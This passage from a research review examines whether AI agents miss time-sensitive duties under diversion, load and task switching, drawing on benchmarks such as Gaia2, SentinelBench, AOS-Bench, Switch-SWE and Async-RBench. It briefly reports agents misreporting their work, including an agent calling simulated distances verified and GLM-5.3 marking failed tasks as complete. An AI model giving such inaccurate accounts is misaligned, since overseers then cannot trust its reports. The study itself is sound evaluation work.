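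The coordinator failed in a different way, because information reached the system but did not lead to the right action. Its subagents looked at the channels more than eight times as often as any other design did, yet it performed only 5% of the duties that depended on a channel other than the clock. When Liu and Gabriel replaced the coordinator's decisions with a majority vote among the subagents, the share of clock duties performed on time rose from 60% to 68%, but the system took 655 wrong actions and its average score dropped to 37.2%.

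Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026) have since run more models through the same week. In November, they reported in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* that, without any memory aid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 each scored 52%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 46% and GLM-4.7 scored 42%. These models are older than GPT-5.4 and had extended reasoning switched off, so the scores do not show that newer models have got worse. The two Claude models illustrate the trade-off. The published rates imply that Sonnet performed 35 of the 81 duties on time and took 18 wrong actions, while Haiku performed 39 and took 46. Several systems, including those proposed by Bei and colleagues and in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026), try to improve such scores by storing intentions separately.

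PM-Bench shows that models often miss duties, but it can't show that diversion is the reason. Its everyday activities, such as choosing between coffee and toast, are not very distracting, and it had no version of the week without them for comparison. TriggerBench is better evidence on whether diversion causes missed duties because it uses matched pairs.

### Is this forgetting?

Models can usually recall the instruction they failed to act on. Zhang and colleagues added a direct question to the end of the same conversations, such as where the user had left a laptop charger. GPT-4o answered at least 98% correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it successfully gave the reminder in more than 90% of the shortest conversations but less than 40% of the longest.

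*Before You Continue* (November 2026) found a similar gap in newer models when it tested whether assistants apply rules about time. In one conversation, a patient has an appointment at 11:30 for a tooth extraction under sedation, and the assistant has said that clear fluids are allowed until two hours before arrival. At 10:05 the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the cutoff for fluids had already passed.

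When asked, the thirteen models in the study worked out elapsed times correctly in 92.4% of cases. But they raised the problem only 30.5% of the time when a user was about to break a rule or had just broken one. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% of the violations, Kimi K3 47.8%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 47.1%, GPT-5.5 36.6% and GPT-5.6 Terra 30.2%. Opus 5 also gave the most false warnings, but only in 7% of the cases where nothing was wrong, compared with an average of 2%.

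Poor arithmetic explains only part of this. In a separate set of 33 scenarios, the models missed about two-thirds of the violations, and they still missed 37% when the system prompt stated how much time had passed. These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because *Before You Continue* deliberately kept test cases that would separate the models. Even so, Opus 5's score suggests that language models can avoid the gap between knowing and acting, and both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 already have successors.

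Psychologists would readily say that an agent has forgotten its duties if it knows them but misses them. In people, prospective memory, which is remembering to do something at the right time, can fail even when they still know the instruction. A direct question helps them remember because it makes clear that the instruction matters now.

For an engineer, though, the word "forget" suggests the wrong fix. In Mittal's prompts and the plain TriggerBench conversations, the instruction stayed in the context window throughout. A bigger window would not have helped with those failures, and a longer conversation would probably have made them worse. Putting the instruction back would help if it were missing, as it can be after the harness has summarized a long conversation.

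Some of the failures may not involve memory. Telling GPT-4o to be hyper-vigilant more than tripled its success on overloaded triggers, even though the instruction added no information about the user's plans. Without the instruction, the model may have detected many of the problems but answered only the question because assistants usually do. Or the instruction may have made it search the conversation more thoroughly. The responses alone don't show which explanation is correct.

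Zhang and colleagues suggest another possibility, that demanding work uses up a model's "spare reasoning capacity". They had a reasoning version of Qwen3 work on a competition math problem between the constraint and the trigger. The model gave the reminder about 76% of the time after roughly 3,000 tokens of reasoning and about 40% after 50,000. Among long stretches of reasoning of similar length, it gave the reminder more often when it had solved the problem (47%) than when it had failed (38%).

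The decline with length is large and convincing. The second difference is much weaker evidence because it rests on only 272 successes and 143 failures. The standard error is about 5 points, so the 9-point gap could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had also altered the software to keep all earlier reasoning in the conversation. Software that discarded it might avoid much of the decline, whatever its cause.

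Asking an agent about its duties is therefore a poor way to test whether it will perform them. If the engineer asked the building's agent at noon how often it should read the chiller pressure, it would very likely give the right answer. But the engineer would learn little about whether the agent would take the reading at ten past twelve, with a tenant waiting for a reply.

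## Can agents react in time when events do not wait for them?

An agent can remember a duty, decide correctly what to do about it and still act too late. Most tests of agents would not reveal this, because the test world does not change while the model thinks. *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform that Meta built for testing agents, gives two well-known examples: SWE-bench, in which agents repair software, and τ-bench, in which they serve customers. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, customer support and coding work this way.

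Pausing a game while models respond can change which model scores higher. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models and simpler decision models on six kinds of computer game, first with the game paused during each response and then with it running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, beat Jev, a decision model that took about half a second, in five of the six paused games. When the games kept running, Jev averaged 13.51 out of 100 and GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51.

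A good decision can become a bad one before it takes effect. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model saw the board. The model took 0.82 seconds to answer, but the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake had already moved down one square by the time it turned left, and it ran into a deadly decoy.

Speed alone was not enough, since ten of the models answered in under a second and the best of them averaged only 16.62. Delays far shorter than the two minutes that the office building's chiller allows hurt performance in these games, so the scores are weak evidence of how a slow model would do in a plant. But they are a good reason not to rely on a paused test to predict how a model will do in a running system.

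### Gaia2

Some of an office assistant's duties have deadlines closer to the chiller's. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. The simulation's clock runs while the model generates text, so a colleague's reply may arrive before the agent has finished reasoning. The notification doesn't reach the model until its next call, as with the pressure warning in the cooling plant.

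By default, the agent receives notifications of new messages, canceled rides and calendar changes, but not of new products in the shop. If the user wants running shoes as soon as they come into stock, the agent has to keep checking the shop. It can also pause for a set time or until the next notification, in which case the simulation skips ahead to the next event.

Gaia2 has 160 time-sensitive scenarios of up to five minutes each. In one, the agent must message the colleagues the user is meeting to ask who will order the cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. A program compares the agent's messages, cab orders and other changes with a list of the correct actions. A timed action counts only if it is no more than 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late, and a single missing action fails the scenario. The agent can look things up any number of times, but the clock keeps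 running while it does.

GPT-5 with high reasoning had the best overall score on the Gaia2 benchmark, 42.1%, but completed none of the time-sensitive scenarios in three runs. Raising its reasoning setting from minimal to high increased its success at carrying out long instructions from 31.9% to 69.2%, but reduced its success on the time-sensitive scenarios from 5.2% to zero. Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking had the best score on those scenarios, at only 8.5%.

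To see how much of this was due to slowness, Froger and colleagues reran the scenarios without counting the time the models took to generate text. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 therefore failed about a third of the scenarios only because it was too slow.

GPT-5 failed the other two-thirds of the scenarios even when thinking took no time, so slow thinking can't explain those failures. Poor judgment is probably the main reason, because GPT-5's 34.4% score under this condition is not far below the 40.4% it scored on scenarios that required it to adapt to events without tight timing. But the harness may have caused some of the failures, because it allowed only one tool call at a time and some scenarios required several actions within a narrow window.

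A clock like this also makes the score depend on the company serving the model. Froger and colleagues corrected for outages and rate limits, but a model on faster hardware would still score higher. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which simulates working days in an organization, avoids this problem by counting every model turn as the same amount of time by default. This makes comparisons of skill fairer, but it would hide what went wrong with GPT-5, because a long deliberation would take no more simulated time than a quick reply.

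There seem to be no published scores for the newest models on the time-sensitive scenarios. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* listed nothing submitted after September 2025, and the best result was still 8.5%. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a multilingual version from August, leaves these scenarios out, apparently because they are among the hardest for leading agents. Newer models may well do better, but GPT-6.1-sol's results in the running games suggest that long reasoning is still a handicap when events move quickly.

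### Thinking and reacting at the same time

If careful thought takes too long and quick answers are careless, an agent could try to combine fast and slow thinking. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared three agent designs in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake toward food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. Each game moved on after the model had generated a fixed number of tokens. If the agent had not chosen a move by then, the game made a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

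The *reactive agent* used DeepSeek-V3, a model that answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step. The *planning agent* used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and took as long as it needed to produce a series of moves. It received no updates from the game while it was reasoning.

The third design, *AgileThinker*, runs both models in parallel threads. Between one move and the next, it works as follows:

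1. The planning thread keeps reasoning about the game as it was when that reasoning began.
2. Shortly before the move is due, the reactive thread reads the current state of the game and everything the planning thread has written so far, even if the plan is unfinished.
3. The reactive thread chooses a move in the time left, while the planning thread carries on.

In one game of Snake, the reactive agent went for the nearest food and crashed three moves later. The planning agent had identified the trap, but it was still working from an earlier board and did not have the snake's new position. In AgileThinker, the reactive thread had both the planner's warning and the current board, so it steered toward safer food.

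The table shows average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved. The times in minutes assume about 21 tokens a second, the speed Wen and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's own service.

| Time allowed per move | Reactive agent | Planning agent | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens (25 minutes) | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 tokens (13 minutes) | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
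| 8,000 tokens (6 minutes) | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 tokens (3 minutes) | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planning agent was the best of the three when it had plenty of time and almost useless when it had little. Its worst result came with about three minutes per move, which is still longer than the chiller's deadline. The reactive agent always finished in time, so its score did not depend on the time allowed, but it did badly on harder games. With 8,000 tokens per move, its average fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

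Cutting off the reasoning model when its time ran out did not work. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per move, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.01, because its interrupted reasoning usually produced no move.

AgileThinker needs access to the model's unfinished reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide. Wen and colleagues therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to test a weaker version in which the reactive thread could read only finished plans. On the road-crossing game with 4,000 tokens per move, this version scored 0.26, compared with 0.05 for planning alone and 0.12 for reacting alone. With 16,000 tokens, it did no better than planning alone. Much of AgileThinker's advantage may therefore come from letting the reactive thread read unfinished reasoning, although this test covered only one game and used a different model.

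The two threads also share the goal of keeping the snake alive, so everything the planner writes could be useful to the reactive thread. If one thread were answering a tenant and the other were watching the chiller, most of what the first wrote would be irrelevant to the second.

### Training against the clock

AgileThinker's designer decides in advance how to divide the time between thinking and acting. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to decide when to stop thinking. They started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used two games, Snake and Frogger (in which a frog crosses a road). Their training method has three parts.

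The games kept running during training, so the model received less reward if it reasoned for too long at the wrong moment. Each new game state entered the context while the model was still reasoning, rather than after its step had ended. The games started at one update every 1,600 tokens and sped up in stages to the target speed, which was as fast as one update every 50 tokens.

Schneider and colleagues then tested the model on game variants it had not seen in training. In one, the frog had to cross the road and return to its starting square. In the other, the snake had to eat numbered pieces of food in order. Averaged over all speeds tested, the model earned 83% of the possible reward, while AgileThinker earned 18%. A model trained with the clock running but a fixed limit on its reasoning earned 61%.

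This result is less damaging to AgileThinker than it looks. The games allowed between 50 and 400 tokens per update, whereas Wen and colleagues never allowed fewer than 4,000, and their reactive thread worked best with about 2,000 to 5,000. AgileThinker also ran on a small model that had learned the games without time pressure. The comparison shows that training under time pressure helps a great deal when there is almost no time to think, but it doesn't show that parallel threads are a bad design for duties with deadlines of a few minutes.

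The experiment also separates slowness from poor judgment more clearly than Gaia2 does, because a frog hit by a car either moved into the car's path or sat still too long while the model was thinking. At 50 tokens per update on the unfamiliar Frogger task, the model trained in paused games lost every game by thinking too long and never made a bad move. The model with the fixed reasoning limit was never too slow, but it lost 76% of its games through bad moves. The fully trained model lost 19% through slowness and 12% through bad moves, and won the rest.

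In Snake, training with the clock running added an average of 48 percentage points to the reward. Showing the model new states while it reasoned added another 10, and speeding up gradually added 17. The new states helped mainly when the model had time to use them, adding 24 points at 200 tokens per update but only 5 at 50.

Models without this training may not benefit from receiving new information while they work. *Async-RBench* (2026) tested nine agents with results from their subagents delivered either while the agents worked or in batches. All nine completed fewer tasks when the results arrived while they worked, though the average difference was small (26.0% compared with 29.7%). In some runs, the main agent finished before using a result that it needed.

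A plant controller would be harder to train this way than a game player, because engineers can't slow down a real chiller for the early lessons and would need a good simulator. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one small model in simple games, and that they measured time in tokens rather than seconds.

### Checking often or waiting for a change

The games require constant action, but a controller spends much of its time waiting. SentinelBench, Microsoft's test of agents that monitor web pages, has 100 tasks that mostly test how well an agent waits. Maldaner and colleagues built ten imitations of popular web applications in which emails arrive and stock prices change according to a script. In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report an event, such as a stock reaching $500. In another 42 it must also act, for instance by opening each chat to look for an attachment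 or applying for a job that mentions a certain skill.

In the remaining 20 tasks the event never happens. Without them, an agent could pass many of the watching tasks by announcing the event just before time ran out. The agent passes a no-event task only if it is still watching at the end.

Each agent had one of two tools for waiting. *Sleep* pauses the agent for a number of seconds it chooses, after which it has to check the page again. Repeated checking like this is called *polling*. *Wait_for* takes a description of the event, such as "a new email to arrive", and a maximum waiting time. The tool saves the text of the page and compares it with the current text once a second. When something new appears, the tool has the model judge whether the change matches the description, and returns control to the agent if it does. A program that uses little compute still polls the page, but the model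 is now *event-driven*, meaning it runs only when something has changed.

| GPT-5.4, tested in 2026 | Sleep, 10-minute tasks | Wait_for, 10-minute tasks | Sleep, 40-minute tasks | Wait_for, 40-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42.3 s | 51.7 s | 38.9 s | 54.8 s |

Sleep cost more because the agents often slept for only 5 to 10 seconds at a time, or not at all. The most expensive 40-minute task cost $31.15. The frequent checks probably also explain why these agents reacted slightly faster, by 16 seconds in the 40-minute tasks.

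Every choice of interval involves this trade-off. An agent that checks every T seconds notices an event T/2 seconds late on average and T seconds late at worst, and it makes 3,600/T checks an hour. Suppose the chiller agent needs 30 seconds to read the pressure and lower the compressor's load. To be sure of meeting its two-minute deadline, it must check at least once every 90 seconds. If a dangerous reading occurs once a month, the agent makes 28,800 checks to catch one event, which costs $288 at a cent per check. Checking twice as often would double the cost, and the agent would notice the event 22.5 seconds sooner on average.

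Frequent checking also gave the agents more chances to stop too early. GPT-5.4 passed 95% of the ten-minute no-event tasks with wait_for but only 70% with sleep. In one failure, it reported that nobody had mentioned the user in a chat and ended the task, although it was supposed to keep watching until somebody did. Most failures with sleep in the 40-minute tasks were of this kind. In a controller, stopping early would be worse than one late check, because the controller would no longer be performing the duty.

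However, agents using wait_for were somewhat more likely to miss an event altogether in the longer tasks. On the ten-minute tasks that required the agent to do more than watch, GPT-5.4 completed 50% with wait_for and 60% with sleep. One possible reason is that the tool checks only the current page for changes, while the agent may need to open a message to see what has changed. An event-driven agent can therefore miss events if it is set to watch the wrong thing.

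The completion rates also include reactions that could be too late in a plant. Most of the events leave a lasting trace, such as an email that stays in the inbox, so an agent could notice one several minutes late and still pass. Maldaner and colleagues propose short-lived events, such as a brief dip in a stock's price, for future tests. In the 40-minute tasks, half of GPT-5.4's successes with wait_for took longer than 54.8 seconds, and the chiller would already have stopped in any that took longer than two minutes.

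### Nobody else is asking

These experiments all test AI agents, but very few involve attention diversion. Most give the agent one task to watch or one game to play, with no person competing for its attention.

Gaia2 comes closest, because it has a user and adds irrelevant messages to its time-sensitive scenarios. But the user speaks again only after the agent has reported back, and *ARE* explains that the clock stops while the agent waits for the next message. So a duty can't come due during a lull in the conversation, and a second person can't start talking to the agent while it deals with the first. *CoworkerBench* has simulated colleagues, but its clock cannot represent a live meeting. The simulation by Li and colleagues, in which an agent tutored someone while food cooked, is a rare test that combines a conversation with events that don't wait for the agent.

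This gap matters even for choosing a waiting tool. Both sleep and wait_for block the agent until they return. If the chiller agent called wait_for with a limit of thirty minutes and a tenant wrote a minute later, an ordinary harness might leave the tenant without an answer for the other twenty-nine. Shortening the waits would keep the agent responsive but bring back the frequent checks and the computation they require. Removing the waits would require another way to wake the agent when the pressure rose. SentinelBench can't show which of these choices works best, because nobody writes to the agent while it waits.

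## What happens when one agent manages many workloads at once?

On an ordinary afternoon, the office building's agent might be watching the chiller while also installing a software update, compiling the month's energy figures and answering two tenants. In experiments, AI agents do worse as the number of jobs grows, either because they never start some of them or because they lose their place in work they have begun.

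Early evidence on this question comes from *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026), which gave three agents lists of office tasks to complete in one long session. When a list grew from about 12 tasks to 46, the share completed fell by roughly half, for example from 16.7% to 8.7%. These figures are rough because they represent only about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46. The agents also had the whole list from the start, whereas a controller's work arrives while it is busy.

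### Tasks that the agent never starts

AOS-Bench, a test by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), releases tasks while the agent is working. The tasks are computing jobs such as building software, training a small image classifier or processing a large data file. A medium workload has 10 tasks that arrive over 20 minutes, and the agent has 150 minutes to finish them. A heavy workload has 20 tasks that arrive over an hour, with a limit of four hours. Everything the agent runs shares four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory.

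New tasks go onto a list, and the agent has to ask for the list to see them. It *claims* a task by marking it as taken. It can then do the task itself or give it to a subagent, and it can have several tasks in progress at once. After the session, a separate program checks the results. Zhu and colleagues also ran each task in its own session with the whole machine available.

| System (tested in 2026) | Medium, alone | Medium, together | Heavy, alone | Heavy, together | Heavy tasks never claimed |
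|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% | 48% |

All five systems lost between 13 and 23 points on the heavy workloads. On the medium ones, the losses of Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were small enough to be due to chance. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.6 points apart when they did the medium tasks one at a time, but 14 points apart when they did them all at once. An operator choosing between them could not have predicted the larger gap from their scores on single tasks.

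The agents lost most of these points on tasks that they never claimed, did not finish in time, or finished only after exceeding the memory limit. The test gives no credit for such tasks. On the heavy workloads, they lost at most 1.3 points to poor work on tasks that they claimed and completed normally.

DeepSeek V4 Pro left almost half of the heavy tasks unclaimed and never worked on more than three at a time. GLM-5.3 was less consistent. It claimed all 20 tasks in nine of its 15 heavy runs, but in the other six it claimed between 5 and 10 and worked on only one or two at a time. In each of those six runs, it issued between 145 and 281 shell commands but called the tool for getting new tasks only 12 to 17 times. Across all of AOS-Bench, requests for new work made up 11% of Claude Opus 5's tool calls and 17% of Kimi K3's, compared with about 3% for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

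The agent could have checked the list at any time, but it kept working on the tasks it already had. The same habit would be dangerous in the office building if the agent had to open a list to see the chiller's warnings.

Zhu and colleagues found that GLM-5.3's median processor use stayed below 30% while tasks were waiting, so an overloaded machine does not explain the unclaimed tasks. But GLM-5.3 needed 12 hours to do a heavy workload's tasks one after another, three times the limit, so it had to overlap them to finish in time.

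A faster system can manage with less overlap between tasks. In a larger workload of 30 tasks, which each system attempted three times, GPT-5.6 Sol never had more than two tasks in progress and still completed 74 of 90. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took one task at a time and completed 11 and 5, respectively. Kimi K3 completed all 30 tasks in its first and third runs but only 6 in its second, when it too took one task at a time. A controller could therefore pass a test once and neglect most of its duties in a later run of the same workload.

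Nobody knows why GLM-5.3 fails to take up tasks in some runs. Two of its six poor runs include a mention that the harness had compacted the conversation, which hints at a cause but doesn't establish one. Failing to take up tasks is also only part of the problem. Even in the runs where GLM-5.3 claimed every task, it averaged 51%, compared with 62.5% for Claude Opus 5.

### A fixed limit of two tasks

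Zhu and colleagues also tested having an ordinary program do the scheduling instead of the model. In two of the four policies in the table, the program started GLM-5.3 on tasks in order of arrival, each in a separate session, with a limit of either one or two at a time. In the other two, GLM-5.3 managed the work itself, with or without written advice about resources and taking on tasks.

| Policy for GLM-5.3 | Medium score | Heavy score | Heavy tasks claimed |
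|---|---|---|---|
| Program, one task at a time | 39.5% | 28.6% | 30% |
| Program, two tasks at a time | 56.6% | 42.8% | 54% |
| Model decides | 53.9% | 44.4% | 76% |
| Model decides, with advice | 60.2% | 39.2% | 86% |

The two-task rule came within four points of the best policy on both kinds of workload. GLM-5.3's own scheduling was much better than doing one task at a time, but almost no better than the two-task rule, which a programmer could write in one line. Separate sessions may have helped the rule by keeping each task's context short, but they can't be the main reason it did well, because the one-task program also used them and had the lowest scores.

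For a controller, this supports letting a simple program decide when to start more work, because work on one task can't keep such a program from checking for the next. But Zhu and colleagues tried these policies only on GLM-5.3, which is poor at taking up tasks. Claude Opus 5 claimed every task without help and lost only 1.8 points on the medium workloads, so a limit of two might have held it back.

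The rule also sets how many tasks run but not which ones. If tenants' requests filled both places, a chiller warning would have to wait until one request was finished. AOS-Bench can't show whether a model would choose better, because its tasks have no deadlines or priorities and the agent has to take them in order of arrival.

Taking on more work does not always help. The written advice led GLM-5.3 to claim more of the heavy tasks, but its score fell by 5 points. When all 20 tasks arrived at once, it claimed them sooner and scored only 29.9%. It exceeded the memory limit in 7 of 15 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when the tasks arrived gradually. *PeakBench* (2026) describes the same tendency in agents that know which tool calls can run in parallel, which start them all at once regardless of the machine's capacity. Software that serves a model to many agents can limit how many run at a time,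 as *HiveMind* (2026) does.

An operator or watchdog can't rely on the agent's own reports to find neglected tasks. When GLM-5.3 managed its own work, between 14% and 23% of the tasks it reported as complete failed the final check, compared with about 12% under the two-task rule.

### Returning to unfinished work

Even an agent that takes up every task may have to put one aside and come back to it. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 programming tasks. The agent receives each task as a series of requests, mostly adapted from real bug reports and code reviews, and later requests build on earlier ones.

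In the uninterrupted version, the agent receives the main task's requests one after another. In the switched version, it also receives requests for four other unfinished tasks from the same software project. A typical switched session has 22 requests and three returns to the main task. Every task has its own copy of the code, and every message names the folder to use, so work on one task can't overwrite another. The main task's requests and final tests are the same in both versions, and only that task counts toward the score.

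| System (tested in 2026) | Uninterrupted | Switched | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.5% | 31.5% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 38.0% | 14.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.0% | 34.5% | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 41.0% | 28.0% | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.5% | 41.5% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.5% | 23.0% | 6.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 6.0 |

The average loss was 11.5 points. Each system attempted each version only once, so the smallest losses could partly be luck, but chance is unlikely to explain why all seven systems lost points.

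GLM-5.3 lost the least on Switch-SWE, but it lost 21 points on AOS-Bench's medium workloads. In Switch-SWE the harness gives the agent each request, while in AOS-Bench the agent must fetch its own tasks. Taking up work and keeping track of it may therefore be separate skills. However, GLM-5.3 ran in a different harness in each test, which could also explain some of the difference.

Chang and colleagues read some of the sessions to see what went wrong. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was changing how a programming library handles default settings. An early request called for an exception for simple yes-or-no options, and a later one extended the change to defaults that a function calculates. After the interruptions, the agent put the exception into the new code but left it out of the old code, where it was also necessary. When it worked without interruptions, it had handled both correctly.

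In another session, GPT-5.6 Sol returned to the right folder and made the repair it intended. But when it was time to submit, it looked through the changes in all five folders and never produced a usable submission for the main task. An AI controller could similarly work out the right chiller setting and then fail to apply it.

Interruptions led to larger losses when they involved a different part of the project. The average loss was 14.9 points when the other tasks changed files in different folders from the main task, and 8.1 points when they changed files in the same folder. But the two groups contained different main tasks, so the location of the files may not be the cause.

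The switched sessions also used between 4.5 and 11 times as many tokens as the uninterrupted ones, so some of the loss may come from reading a longer conversation rather than from switching. An uninterrupted session with the same amount of unrelated text would have helped separate the two effects.

Chang and colleagues recovered most of the score lost to task switching without changing the model. They wrote an extension for OpenCode, a coding harness. When the agent returns to a task, the extension selects the parts of the conversation relevant to that task and adds short notes on its requirements, progress and remaining work. The extension raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score in switched sessions from 31.5% to 47.0%, and GLM-5.3's from 43.0% to 48.5%. Both models then scored within a point of their results in uninterrupted sessions, which the extension hardly changed. Selecting the history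 accounted for about two-thirds of the gain, and the notes for the rest.

A controller's duties overlap more than these programming tasks do. If a filter sorts messages by task, it might omit a tenant's remark about a chemical smell from the history the agent sees when it next checks the chiller. A separate subagent might never receive the remark either. The extension reduces this risk by keeping the whole history when it is uncertain which task a message belongs to, but it could still assign a message to the wrong task with high confidence.

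### Results that arrive after the plan

A subagent's report can also interrupt the main agent and may change what it should do. *Async-RBench* found that agents complete fewer tasks when such reports arrive while the agents are working. It also scored how agents respond to the reports. Its software holds back one important report until the main agent has made a decision or produced a file that the report could affect. The 200 tasks cover eight scenarios. The table gives the average score of nine agents, out of 100.

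| Scenario | Example | Good response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late authority | The correct details of an invoice arrive after the agent has filled in a summary | Correct the summary and check it | 29.1 |
| Stale report | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | Keep the newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting reports | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | Weigh the evidence and revise the ranking | 31.2 |
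| Duplicate report | A message that some work is complete arrives twice | Avoid repeating anything | 8.6 |
| Partial report | Separate columns arrive before the complete table | Treat them as provisional | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | One subagent declines its part of a delivery order | Reassign that part and keep the rest | 12.2 |
| Changed scope | A soundtrack arrives after the agent has planned to attach it to one slide | Make it play across all the slides | 57.5 |
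| Late critical result | A key diagnosis is late, and fewer subagents can now run | Decide whether to wait or cancel, and keep finished work | 60.7 |

Half of each score is for the outcome, and the other half is for how the agent got there. The process half has up to four criteria: making the necessary changes, preserving valid work, avoiding forbidden changes and repeating the relevant checks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra worked late requirements into a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The task had no forbidden changes, so only three process criteria applied. The agent met two of them and all the outcome criteria, for a score of 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or about 83.

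*Async-RBench* reports this score separately from whether the agent completed the whole task, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose the building's agent ignores a pressure warning, and the pressure happens to fall by itself. The building stays cool, so a test of the final result would record a success. Another agent might handle the warning perfectly but fail the test because of an error in the energy report. An engineer who saw only the final results would choose the first agent to watch the chiller, even though it ignored the warning.

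The two measures also ranked the agents differently. Qwen3.7 Plus had the third-best response score but was seventh at completing tasks, while DeepSeek V4 Pro was sixth on responses and third on tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best response score, at only 45.1. Higher scores were possible, since reference programs written for the events averaged between 96 and 99.

The low scores for duplicates and subagent failures should be read with some caution, because an agent scored zero if it ended its run before the report arrived, which is a different mistake from handling the report badly. Telling the agent to reconsider its whole plan after every report raised scores by only about 3 points for the three agents that tried it, and required 7% to 10% more model calls.

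### Evidence that nobody uses

Agents can also receive the information they need and do nothing with it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions or writing programs. The error that led to the failure typically appeared about a fifth of the way through the run, so there was usually time to correct it.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

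An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, a team stuck in a loop would make a new plan based on the same false belief and end up in another loop. In the office building, an agent that believed a faulty sensor was causing the pressure warnings could keep changing its plan without ever lowering the compressor's load.

These figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their sample leaves out every run that succeeded because an agent noticed a contradiction and corrected its mistake. A language model also did all the classification, and no human checked its reliability. Some of the failures were not entirely the agents' fault. In more than half of the 29 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed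 a final answer that no agent had produced.

Each of these teams had a single assignment, so a heavy workload can't explain why the evidence went unused. Splitting a controller's work among several agents might therefore not prevent this kind of neglect.

### Tasks of equal importance

These experiments all test AI agents, but mostly on computing tasks of similar importance. In AOS-Bench, an agent that neglects a data file to finish building software hasn't obviously prioritized the wrong task. In Switch-SWE, only the main task affects the score, but the agent doesn't know which task that is. The results are good evidence that agents neglect work under load, but they don't show an agent neglecting a critical duty to handle a trivial request.

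*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) came closer by giving simulated personal assistants tasks that differed in urgency. One measure was whether the agent put urgent work first and explicitly deferred the competing task. Claude Opus 5 did both 51.7% of the time, and every other model did so less than 20% of the time. The main tests were run with reasoning switched off, which may have lowered the scores. An agent could also fail by doing the urgent task promptly without explicitly deferring the other one, so a low score does not necessarily mean that it chose the wrong task.

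## Has this happened to AI agents running real operations?

No public report shows an AI agent missing a critical duty in a real operation because it was busy with a conversation. Such a report would have to show that the agent missed a duty, that it was in a live interaction when the duty came due, and that it would otherwise have done the duty on time. Several real cases meet some of these conditions.

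Most of the examples come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts language models in charge of small businesses to see what goes wrong. The rest come from software companies that use agents to investigate faults in their own systems.

| Case | Did the agent miss a duty? | Was it in a live interaction at the time? | Likeliest explanation of any miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-night chats between two shop agents | None reported | Yes, with each other | |
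| San Francisco shop opens without staff | Yes | Not reported | Poor planning |
| San Francisco shop's forgotten attendance policy | Yes, for months | Not reported | Nothing prompted the agent to look up the rule |
| Stockholm café's late bread orders | Yes, repeatedly | Not reported | Unclear |
| Agents that investigate software alarms | None reported | Sometimes | |

### The shop in Anthropic's office

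In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge, under the name Claudius. Claudius set prices, monitored stock and reordered products while employees messaged it on Slack. The shop's full history would not fit in the context window, so Claudius had a tool for keeping notes.

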